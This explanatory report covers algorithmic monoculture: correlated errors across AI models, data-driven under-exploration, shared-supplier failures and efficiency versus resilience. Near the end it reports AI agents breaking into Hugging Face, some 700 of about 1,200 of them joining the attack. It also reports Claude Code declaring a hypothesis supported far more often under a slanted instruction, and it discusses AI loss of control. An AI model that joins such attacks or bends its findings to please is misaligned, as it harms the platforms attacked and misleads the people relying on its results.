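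It is also hard to know whether AI caused the difference. Scientists may already have been working on popular, data-rich problems and adopted AI because it suited those problems. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found that AI users published more and were cited more, but this doesn't explain why their topics were closer together. Part of the gap could come from vocabulary. Two papers that mention neural networks share some wording, so the software may place them closer together than their scientific subjects justify.

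The findings are also based more on older tools than on recent ones. The AI methods in the study include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which scientists have used for decades to find patterns in data. Hao and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same narrowing with generative AI. But in most of these cases a scientist chose the question and used AI to answer it, unlike the imagined Fleming, whose software chose the question for him.

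### Looking where the data are

If data can narrow research even when no software chooses the topics, better data might sometimes make discovery less likely. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. The title refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Suppose five researchers each choose one of five projects in each of two years. One project is worth 100 a year to anyone who works on it, one is worth 50, and the other three are worth nothing. The researchers know this, but they don't know which project is which. If they each choose at random in the first year, they earn 30 each on average, and there is a 67% chance that somebody finds the best project. If somebody does, they can all work on it in the second year.

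Now suppose accurate data show which project is worth 50. The other four are worth an average of 25, so all five researchers choose the one they know about. Each earns 50 in both years, and they never find the best project.

One of them could still explore. She would earn 25 on average in the first year. In the second year, everyone would have a 25% chance of earning 100 and would otherwise earn the safe 50, for an average of 62.5. Her expected total is 87.5, compared with 100 if she stayed with the known project. But her four colleagues would gain 12.5 each, or 50 altogether. The group would therefore gain 37.5 on average, even though she has no personal reason to explore.

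If the data showed that one project was worthless, the researchers would choose among the other four, and their chance of finding the best one would rise to 76%. If the data identified the best project, they could all choose it immediately. Data can do harm when it reveals a project that is good enough to attract everyone but is not the best.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found the same problem in an online experiment. Giving participants the true value of one attractive but inferior project lowered their earnings by 17% and their chance of discovering the best one by 54%, compared with giving them no data. They also found suggestive evidence that data on moderately promising genetic targets delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years.

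The experiment gives stronger evidence of causation than the study of scientific papers, because the researchers controlled what people knew. It also suggests that predictive models aren't the only cause of the problem, since the data were accurate, there was no average error to minimise, and people chose to stop looking. A predictive tool could make this worse by drawing attention to options with good records. But an algorithm designed to explore could direct some people towards options without any data, which they wouldn't otherwise choose.

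### Commuters who tried a new route

People also explore too little in everyday life, as a London Underground strike showed in February 2014. The strike closed many stations but not all, so many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used travel-card records to compare their journeys before, during and after the strike in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*.

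About 5% of the affected commuters kept a new route afterwards. They had evidently been using a worse one before, in some cases perhaps for years. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that some people had chosen their routes from a misleading map.

Larcom and colleagues estimate that the time these commuters saved eventually exceeded the time everyone lost to the strike. Lasting gains for a small minority can make up for a short disruption. Suppose a strike delayed 100 commuters by ten minutes on each of two mornings, for a total of 2,000 minutes. If five of them found a route two minutes faster, they would together save ten minutes every morning and make up the lost time in 200 working days.

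This is evidence that forced variety can help people who have settled into a routine, but it doesn't support the claim that route-planning software caused the problem in Loi and van der Plas's story. The London commuters' routine came from habit and a distorted map, and an app with accurate journey times could have shown many of them the faster route without a strike. The study measured only travel time, not whether a new route led anyone to a new interest such as the guitar.

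### Discoveries made by AI

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the claim that models trained on the past miss exceptional cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

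Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The analysis therefore doesn't support the idea that AI found only counterexamples, which can be found just by searching through enough cases.

Language models first learn by minimising their average error in predicting existing text, and many are then trained further with rewards for correct answers. Some of the mathematical problems they have solved had defeated mathematicians for decades, so the solutions were not in the training data. This shows that a system that learns from past work can do more than repeat it. Loi and van der Plas's concern about lost discoveries has to be weighed against the discoveries that people would have made much later, or not at all, without such systems.

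Part of the explanation is that in mathematics an AI system can try many approaches to a proof, and a computer can check whether a finished one is correct. A failed attempt uses some computing time but harms nobody, much like the bad batch of hummus that the cook in Taleb's example can throw away. The system doesn't need to predict which approach will work, as long as it can generate enough different ones and check the results.

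But the analysis ranked problems by how often people had already discussed them, so it covered the best-known questions in mathematics. Solving those is different from noticing a question that nobody has asked. Fleming's discovery began with a contaminated dish that he had not planned to study. We can't tell from a count of famous problems whether AI would help mathematicians notice the equivalent, or whether they will neglect obscure questions while AI makes such rapid progress on well-known ones.

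Investors and employers also lack a quick way to check their choices. A venture capitalist may wait ten years to find out whether a startup was exceptional, and each attempt is expensive. An employer who rejects an applicant usually never learns what that person would have achieved. An AI system could suggest thousands of unusual founders or candidates as easily as it tries thousands of proofs, but somebody would have to fund or hire them to find out which suggestions were good.

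## Are decisions becoming more alike across domains, and could they fail together?

A founder rejected by one investor's software can try another investor, and a job applicant rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere. This helps only if the next organisation doesn't make the same mistake.

### Counting the people whom everyone fails

Suppose three lenders each use a model that rejects 10% of applicants. If the rejections are independent, all three will reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of people, or 10 in every 10,000. If it turns out that all three rejected 500, the true rate is 50 times what independence predicts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it by the same ratio:

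observed rate of failure by every model / product of the models' separate failure rates

Independent decisions would give a ratio of 1. If the three lenders shared one model, they would all reject the same 1,000 people, and the ratio would be 100.

A failure can be a rejection or a mistake. Three good lenders should all reject someone who is certain to default, so it is usually more informative to count mistakes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, did this for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands, or whether a text is positive or negative. On all 11 datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than independence predicts. The published error rates for four of the datasets give these results:

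| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that both others also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 | 42% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |
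| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |

The ratio is a poor guide to how much a second opinion would help. It is by far the highest for AMNIST, because accurate systems would almost never all fail by chance, yet when the best AMNIST system was wrong, at least one of the others was usually right. The last column is a better guide. On many of the datasets, both competitors also made about half of the best system's errors.

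Some cases are harder than others, and this alone can raise the ratio. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of cases overall, but on 35% of a difficult quarter and less than 2% of the rest. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, all three will fail on about 1.1% of cases, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected if all cases were equally hard. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty would have to be roughly this uneven to explain their results. The systems failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that people found easy. Whatever the cause, a person whom all three systems fail can't solve the problem by switching from one to another.

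Better models didn't help these people much. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its improvement was on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Amazon's system, for example, became more accurate on WAIMAI overall, but it corrected 78 errors that both competitors shared and made 78 new errors that they also shared.

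Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components cause shared failures. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained models for different tasks either on the same people or on separate samples. Models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. Average accuracy was almost identical, so an organisation that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

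Sharing a model had less consistent effects. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, models built on one large pre-trained model failed together less than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained model's much broader data kept the models built on it from learning patterns peculiar to one small collection. Shared components can therefore make failures more or less alike, depending on what they replace.

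### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many organisations now use large language models for work that once required specialised systems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs among 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and size.

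Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring agreement, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sets of questions, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

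However, nobody knows how difficult a question is independently of who is answering it, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it look difficult, and the analysis finds no excess agreement. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models on that test are fairly independent or so alike that the test can't detect it.

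Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, approach the problem from the other end, by looking for a kind of difference between models that predicts which pairs will err together. Their measure uses file compression. If two answers each compress to 400 bytes, and both together compress to 600, they have a lot of structure in common. The standard distance between them is

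(600 − 400) / 400 = 0.5

Two answers with nothing in common would need about 800 bytes together, giving a distance of about 1. Tieman and Markou calculated these distances between 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and removed the part that the answers' length and mix of characters could explain. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests. Because some wrong answers are more common than others, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair should agree by chance.

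Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their answers. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did little to predict which models would fail together. This resembles the ecologists' point that the number of species matters less than whether they respond differently to the same shock.

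Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five models that would vote on each answer. The chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, while equally capable groups gave 12.7, so picking models for variety removed about a tenth of the errors. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was small partly because the 38 models, though they came from 20 providers, varied so little.

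Other research on voting has found limited gains too. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would reach a correct majority on 98% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of them, less than the best model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not have known which one.

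*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. It did find some in open-ended mathematics and programming, and also in science when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models made these shared failures look several times rarer than they were. Real decisions often have no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate the risk that every model fails at once.

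An organisation might respond by having one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate what this can achieve. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, so choosing a checker from another family helps only slightly. Halving both models' error rates helps much more, lowering the share to 4.2% even at a correlation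 of 0.36. In the tests, using different families reduced the measured rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

If employers make similar errors in hiring, the same people could be denied interviews everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, where each employer had one job to fill, employers did best with the newest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

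None of these tests includes a common shock. They show that models often share errors on existing questions with known answers, but we can only guess whether their errors would be more or less alike after an event that none of them had seen.

### People who use the same tool

Models can also make decisions more alike when people still make the final choice. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied about 52,000 players on an online chess platform where AI can analyse their games. Groups of players who had used more of this feedback chose from a narrower range of openings. Riedl and Bogert concluded that the feedback was responsible after comparing the variety of openings just before and just after 42 changes to the platform.

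The players may simply have learned which openings are better. The rules of chess don't change, so a forgotten opening is unlikely to become essential. A narrower range of business strategies or crops could be more dangerous, because conditions do change and nobody can look up the best response in advance.

Experiments on creative work have found a similar narrowing. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports a toy-design task in which only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies and found that AI assistance reduced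 the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but it is based on a small number of experiments.

The size of the effect depends on the task and on how people use the tool. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, one AI idea raised the average similarity of the stories from about 90.0 to 90.8 on a scale where identical stories would score 100. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from AI personas with deliberately varied characters, and the stories were no more alike than those of unaided writers. With only 97 stories, the study could have missed a small effect, but its estimates make an effect as large as the original unlikely. The increased similarity in the original experiment may have come less from using AI than from everyone asking it for ideas in the same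 way.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed four studies and found that ideas generated by AI alone were less varied than people's in all four, though the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

The best counterexample comes from two newer systems, the AI agents Claude Code and Codex. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had each agent test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of social scientists had already tested with the same data. A sample of 20 human teams ran an average of 16 statistical analyses each, while Codex ran 18 per attempt and Claude Code 53. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and Claude Code's were more varied, and the agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans'. However, the study covered only one research question,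 and the agents could search the web, so they may have read about the original project.

Still, the result suggests that 20 runs of one model can produce as much variety as 20 separate teams. The runs differ by chance, as do the choices of the animals that pick randomly between the valley and the plateau.

But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of attempts in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. If many organisations gave their agents the same slanted instruction, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion even if the agents used different methods.

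### How alike were human decisions before?

The effect of switching from people to models depends on how varied people's decisions were before, and people are not always more varied than models. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists who judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. But the models' shared failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin. For those patients, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

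Judges can be less alike. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to individual judges' past decisions. The rules for one judge mispredicted about 6% of that judge's own decisions, but they did not fit the decisions of two colleagues. Some other pairs of judges were more similar. A shared model would remove this variety, and many people would welcome that, since a defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on which judge is working that day.

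On questions of taste or reasonableness, language models seem to vary less than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people to make legal judgements about what is reasonable, and on some questions the models' answers clustered in a way that people's did not. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' choices with what people marked as they read. The models agreed with one another several times more than with the readers.

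The comparison is harder for predictions about the future. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two forecasters' errors therefore include the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If half of all events happen, and two people each write down an unrelated random number between 30% and 70% for each event, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95. The human figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

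All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Spiro detected no shift in the crowd's forecasts towards the models'. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it covered a period soon after the launch, when few forecasters can have relied on AI. The crowd's errors on different topics already resembled the models' before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people.

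Replacing people with models probably removes the most variety on questions that have no agreed answer, to which people bring different tastes and experiences. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that models make uniform decisions where people made varied ones.

### Do most organisations decide this way?

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures are only a rough guide to whether "most organizations" follow models' recommendations, which is Loi and van der Plas's condition. The survey would count a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it may miss a lender whose staff don't think of an old credit-scoring formula as AI. It also counts a shop and a national bank as one business each.

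The number of firms that a faulty AI model affects depends on how many firms use AI and what share of them use the same supplier. If a quarter of firms use AI for a decision and the largest supplier serves 40% of them, a fault in its model reaches 10% of firms. If 80% of firms use AI and one supplier serves half of them, the fault reaches 40%.

Figures on suppliers are patchy, and some are old. Bommasani and colleagues cite HireVue's 2021 statement that 700 companies used its hiring tools, including more than 30% of the 100 largest American companies. They also quote the policy researcher Alex Engler, who counted five to ten prominent vendors of software that helps American colleges manage enrolment and described their methods as "markedly similar". Neither figure measures how alike the resulting decisions are, since a vendor can adapt its model to each client and a client can overrule the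 model.

On these figures, Loi and van der Plas's condition does not hold across the economy. It may hold for some steps in some fields, such as screening applicants at large companies, where a few suppliers serve many of the organisations a person is likely to approach.

### How a failure could cross from one domain to another

A recession can hurt banks, employers and colleges at once, whatever software they use. These organisations might also fail together because their systems have something in common.

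The simplest connection between domains is a shared supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which then crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still large because many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many computers by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

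An ordinary software defect caused the outage, and no predictive model or expected-loss optimisation was involved. The outage shows only that one component can stop work in fields that otherwise have little to do with one another. A faulty update to a widely used predictive model could reach as many organisations, but the computers would keep running and the model would keep producing plausible outputs. It might therefore take months rather than minutes for anyone to notice that the organisations using it had begun rejecting the wrong people.

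Shared training data could have a similar effect even if every organisation had its own supplier. Suppose lenders, landlords and employers all use models trained on data from ten good economic years, when people who had been out of work for six months were often unreliable. After a recession, many reliable people have been out of work that long. Organisations relying on these models would turn them away, and someone who needed a job, a flat and a loan to start again might be refused all three.

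One system's output can also become another's input. Suppose a bank, a landlord and an insurer each misjudge 5% of people. If they judge independently, all three will misjudge about one person in 8,000. If the landlord and the insurer rely only on the bank's credit score, all three will misjudge one person in 20. Adding a model to check the score might not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade other models tend to overrate models less accurate than they are, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

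People also have more to gain from cheating when many organisations share a model. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the objection that monoculture makes it too easy to game the system without becoming better qualified. Someone who discovered which phrases impress a widely used screening tool could fool every employer that relied on it.

Each of these failures would do more damage if organisations had lost the ability to work without the system. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives the example of a dairy farm that used to order supplies on paper and now depends on remote servers. If the servers fail, the farmer may not know what is in stock or how much to order, and may be unable to feed the cows.

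Manheim's basic model assumes that a system stops if any of its parts stops. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

A farm that depends on ten services, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, has a 9.6% chance of losing at least one. If the farm has a manual backup for each that works nine times in ten, the chance of being left without a service falls to about 1%. Losing the skill to use the backups makes the farm almost ten times as likely to be left without a service, even though the services are as reliable as before, and nobody would notice the added risk while they were all working. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airlines in India were able to issue handwritten boarding passes because their staff could still do the job without computers.

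### Could the weakening become catastrophic?

Manheim takes the argument much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that humanity might invent a technology that destroys civilisation by default, which he called a "black ball". Manheim proposes that a civilisation could also ruin itself by accumulating technologies that are harmless individually. Each new technology depends on earlier ones, and competition rewards efficiency more than spare capacity. Manheim argues that if development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

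Manheim says this is true only if three assumptions hold: at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient; people do not become so rich that they can easily afford safeguards; and weaknesses remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise.

The internet is a difficult case for the first assumption, because computer networks have grown enormously without becoming fragile. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to cope with faults, and that a design for expected faults may fail when an unexpected one occurs. That warning is fair, but the reply also implies that growing complexity doesn't make fragility inevitable, since the outcome depends on what people choose to build and pay for.

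In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, as many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, interact and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse. Most discussions of AI catastrophe focus instead on a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

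The argument depends on damage occurring faster than people repair it. Suppose a country can withstand a shock of size 100, but each year it loses 5 units of this capacity and rebuilds 4. After 40 years it can withstand only 60, so a shock of 70, which it would once have survived, would overwhelm it. If it rebuilt 5 units a year, its capacity would stay at 100. Nobody has measured either rate for a real society, so this decline is worth watching for but hasn't been shown to be happening.

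*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. One of its four requirements for control is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Owning the resources is not enough, because the people or systems making the decisions also have to use them. On this account, a country could have plenty of money to lend after a disaster and still lack requisite variety, if every bank followed its model and refused to lend to the businesses that needed it.

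Chin and colleagues conclude that AI systems far below superintelligence could cause people to lose some control, even if no AI gains control. This makes Loi and van der Plas's concern part of a larger one about safety. But Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and temporarily losing it over lending would be far less serious than the end of civilisation.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few AI models and datasets dominate the field, and that building AI into farming and many other industries could erode Indigenous knowledge and make communities and ecosystems less resilient. Their case studies draw on a literature review and interviews with six experts, and are meant to illustrate these harms rather than show how common they are.

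### Reasons for doubt

There is no documented case of several domains failing together because their predictive models made the same mistake. The nearest recent example came in July 2026, when AI agents at a single company, OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tieman and Markou cite the incident as evidence that a population of near-identical agents can fail together. But the agents were communicating with one another, and the attack didn't cause banks, hospitals or employers to fail.

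The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. A silent failure would be hard to recognise, because people turned away by every organisation wouldn't know that the same error was responsible, and no organisation could see the others' decisions. If such disasters are rare, a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low, as with the town that had never recorded a flood.

Society also has many buffers between a bad prediction and a collapse. Staff can overrule a model, rejected people can appeal, and banks hold capital. Three-quarters of American businesses don't use AI, according to the Census figures, and they can keep working and take on customers whom other firms have failed. Although the hypothesis is pessimistic, Manheim thinks the risk from modern farming's dependence on technology is "likely not yet critical".

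Organisations also replace AI models quickly, often within months, so a fault may not last long enough to do much harm. Replacement helps most with faults that somebody has noticed, and less with errors that successive models share. The commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied improved least on the people whom all of them had failed. Fast replacement can also make simultaneous failure more likely if everyone switches to the same new model in the same month, before anyone has seen how it behaves in a bad year.

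## Does efficiency reduce resilience, and what does variability cost?

Efficiency can increase resilience because it creates wealth, which can pay for sea walls and spare hospital beds. Manheim's prediction that society will become ever more fragile assumes that people gain efficiency by giving up resilience. If the two always conflicted, every improvement in prediction would reduce resilience in ways people might not notice.

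### A forest designed for the usual lightning

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or stands empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester wants to maximise the yield, which is the share of squares that still hold trees after the fire, averaged over all the places the spark might land.

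If the forester plants at random on a large grid, the yield rises until trees cover about 59% of the squares. Beyond that point most of the trees join into one cluster, which a single spark can destroy. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can achieve yields above 90% with Carlson and Doyle's procedure. It adds one tree at a time wherever that raises the expected yield most, which leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks.

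Firebreaks take up land, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculate the best size for each patch of trees between firebreaks. If p is the local chance of a spark, the best area is proportional to

p^(−2/3)

Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. The eastern patches should then be 100 times as large. If each western patch covers 0.1% of the forest and each eastern patch 10%, the average fire burns about 0.11% of the forest. But if the weather changes and sparks become equally common everywhere, the average fire burns about 5%, or 46 times as much.

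Carlson and Doyle call this combination highly optimized tolerance. The forest withstands the sparks its designer expected well, but it is extremely sensitive to a change in their pattern or a flaw in the design, such as one tree growing in a firebreak. They suggest that the designer could estimate the pattern of sparks from past events, which makes the forest a good analogy for average-loss training.

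However, although the optimised forest in this example is sensitive to surprises and has more to lose, it may still do better than a random forest. Even after the weather changes, it loses only 5% of its area to an average fire, while a random forest never yields more than about 60%.

Maximising the average yield allows some very large fires even when the forester has the probabilities right. Newman and colleagues therefore tried an objective that penalises large losses more than proportionally. In one version, losing 90% of the forest counts as about 143 times as bad as losing half. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, this reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 0.888. Both versions made the largest fires much rarer and ruled out the loss of the whole forest. They expect, but did not test, that such forests would also cope better with design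 flaws and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They also warn that safety could reduce the yield more in other models.

In these models, a single forester plans the whole forest, whereas Loi and van der Plas worry about many organisations optimising separately. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divides the forest among many owners who each maximise their own yield. As the number of owners grows, the forest becomes more uniform, its firebreaks match the pattern of lightning less closely, and very large fires become more likely. But the forest stays surprisingly robust, partly because neighbouring owners end up cooperating without planning to.

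Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system. It proves that optimisation *can* produce brittleness, but we need other evidence to know how often it does.

### Running close to capacity

Suppose a hospital normally has 850 patients. With 1,000 beds it is 85% full, and with 867 it is 98% full. The smaller hospital saves the cost of 133 beds. If an epidemic raises the number of patients by 10%, to 935, the larger hospital still has room, but the smaller one is 68 beds short.

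A hospital that minimises expected loss may still keep those beds. Suppose the epidemic has a 10% chance of occurring in any year. The smaller hospital could cover it by adding 68 beds, which would be worthwhile if the loss from turning a patient away is more than ten times the cost of keeping an empty bed for a year. But a manager with no such epidemic on record, like the town with no recorded flood, may conclude that the spare beds are a waste.

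Some systems break down even without an outside shock. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) notes that transport, logistics and production systems are often most efficient close to the point of breakdown. It also warns that naive optimisation tends to remove differences and spare parts from a system. Its main example is a busy road, where cars are so close together that one driver's braking forces the next to brake harder, and the disturbance can grow into a jam.

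Suppose a lane can carry 2,200 cars an hour at its peak, but a jam forms after 15 minutes and cuts the flow to 1,800 an hour for the rest of a two-hour rush. The lane carries 3,700 cars in total, but would have carried 4,000 if traffic lights on the entry roads had held the flow at a steady 2,000 an hour. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes this effect and recommends staying far enough from the unstable point to keep traffic moving. In this case, efficiency and resilience conflict only if the road's managers judge it by its best 15 minutes rather than the whole rush hour.

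The computer scientist Moshe Vardi applied the argument to computing in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, Vardi (2020) complains that his field teaches students to analyse algorithms almost entirely by the time and memory they use. He contrasts this with sexual reproduction, which seems an inefficient way to search for the fittest organism, because a method that makes repeated small changes to one solution usually finds better answers than one that mixes pairs of solutions. But sex favours genes that work well alongside many other genes, which helps a species adapt when its environment changes.

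Vardi acknowledges that engineers have long built computer systems to survive faults, and wants algorithms to be designed with the same concern. Two years later, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had "grossly underestimated" how much the pursuit of efficiency had reduced resilience. Neither essay measures that loss, and we can't tell from the pandemic alone whether a less efficient economy would have coped better.

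### Do efficient road networks cope worse?

Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, looked for a trade-off between efficiency and resilience in the roads of 40 American urban areas. They used maps and population data to model how commuters travel, and defined efficiency as a low average delay per commuter. In this model, they then slowed a random 5% of roads almost to a standstill. This increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles but 56% in San Francisco, although the two cities have similar delays on a normal day.

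They conclude that efficiency and resilience "are not correlated", but their figures give a correlation of 0.49 between a city's normal delay and the delay that the disruption adds. Cities with less congestion on a normal day therefore tended to have less delay added by the disruption, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Virginia Beach and Jacksonville were among the exceptions: traffic there normally flows well, but a mild disruption causes long delays.

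The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures added delay in hours rather than as a percentage. If a disruption raises delays by a quarter everywhere, it adds 10 hours a year in a city that normally has 40, and 20 hours in a city that normally has 80. This would produce a positive correlation even if all cities were equally resilient in percentage terms. The results also come from a model. Its estimates of normal delays had a correlation of 0.63 with real delays in the 20 cities used to check it, but its estimates of the effect of closing 5% of a city's roads were not tested against real closures.

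Efficiency also means something different in the study than in the hospital example. A city can have short delays because it built more roads than it usually needs, and those extra roads give drivers other routes when one closes. A hospital with 133 spare beds likewise has short waiting times. Because short delays can come from spare capacity, the study doesn't show that a city could remove roads without becoming more fragile.

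### Lean firms in the pandemic

Supply chains are a better test, because firms deliberately cut their stocks to save money. Under just-in-time production, parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them. Suppose one factory keeps enough parts for two days and another keeps enough for 30, and their supplier closes for 20 days. The first factory stops for 18 days while the second keeps working. But if customers disappear instead, the second factory has paid for a month of parts it can't use.

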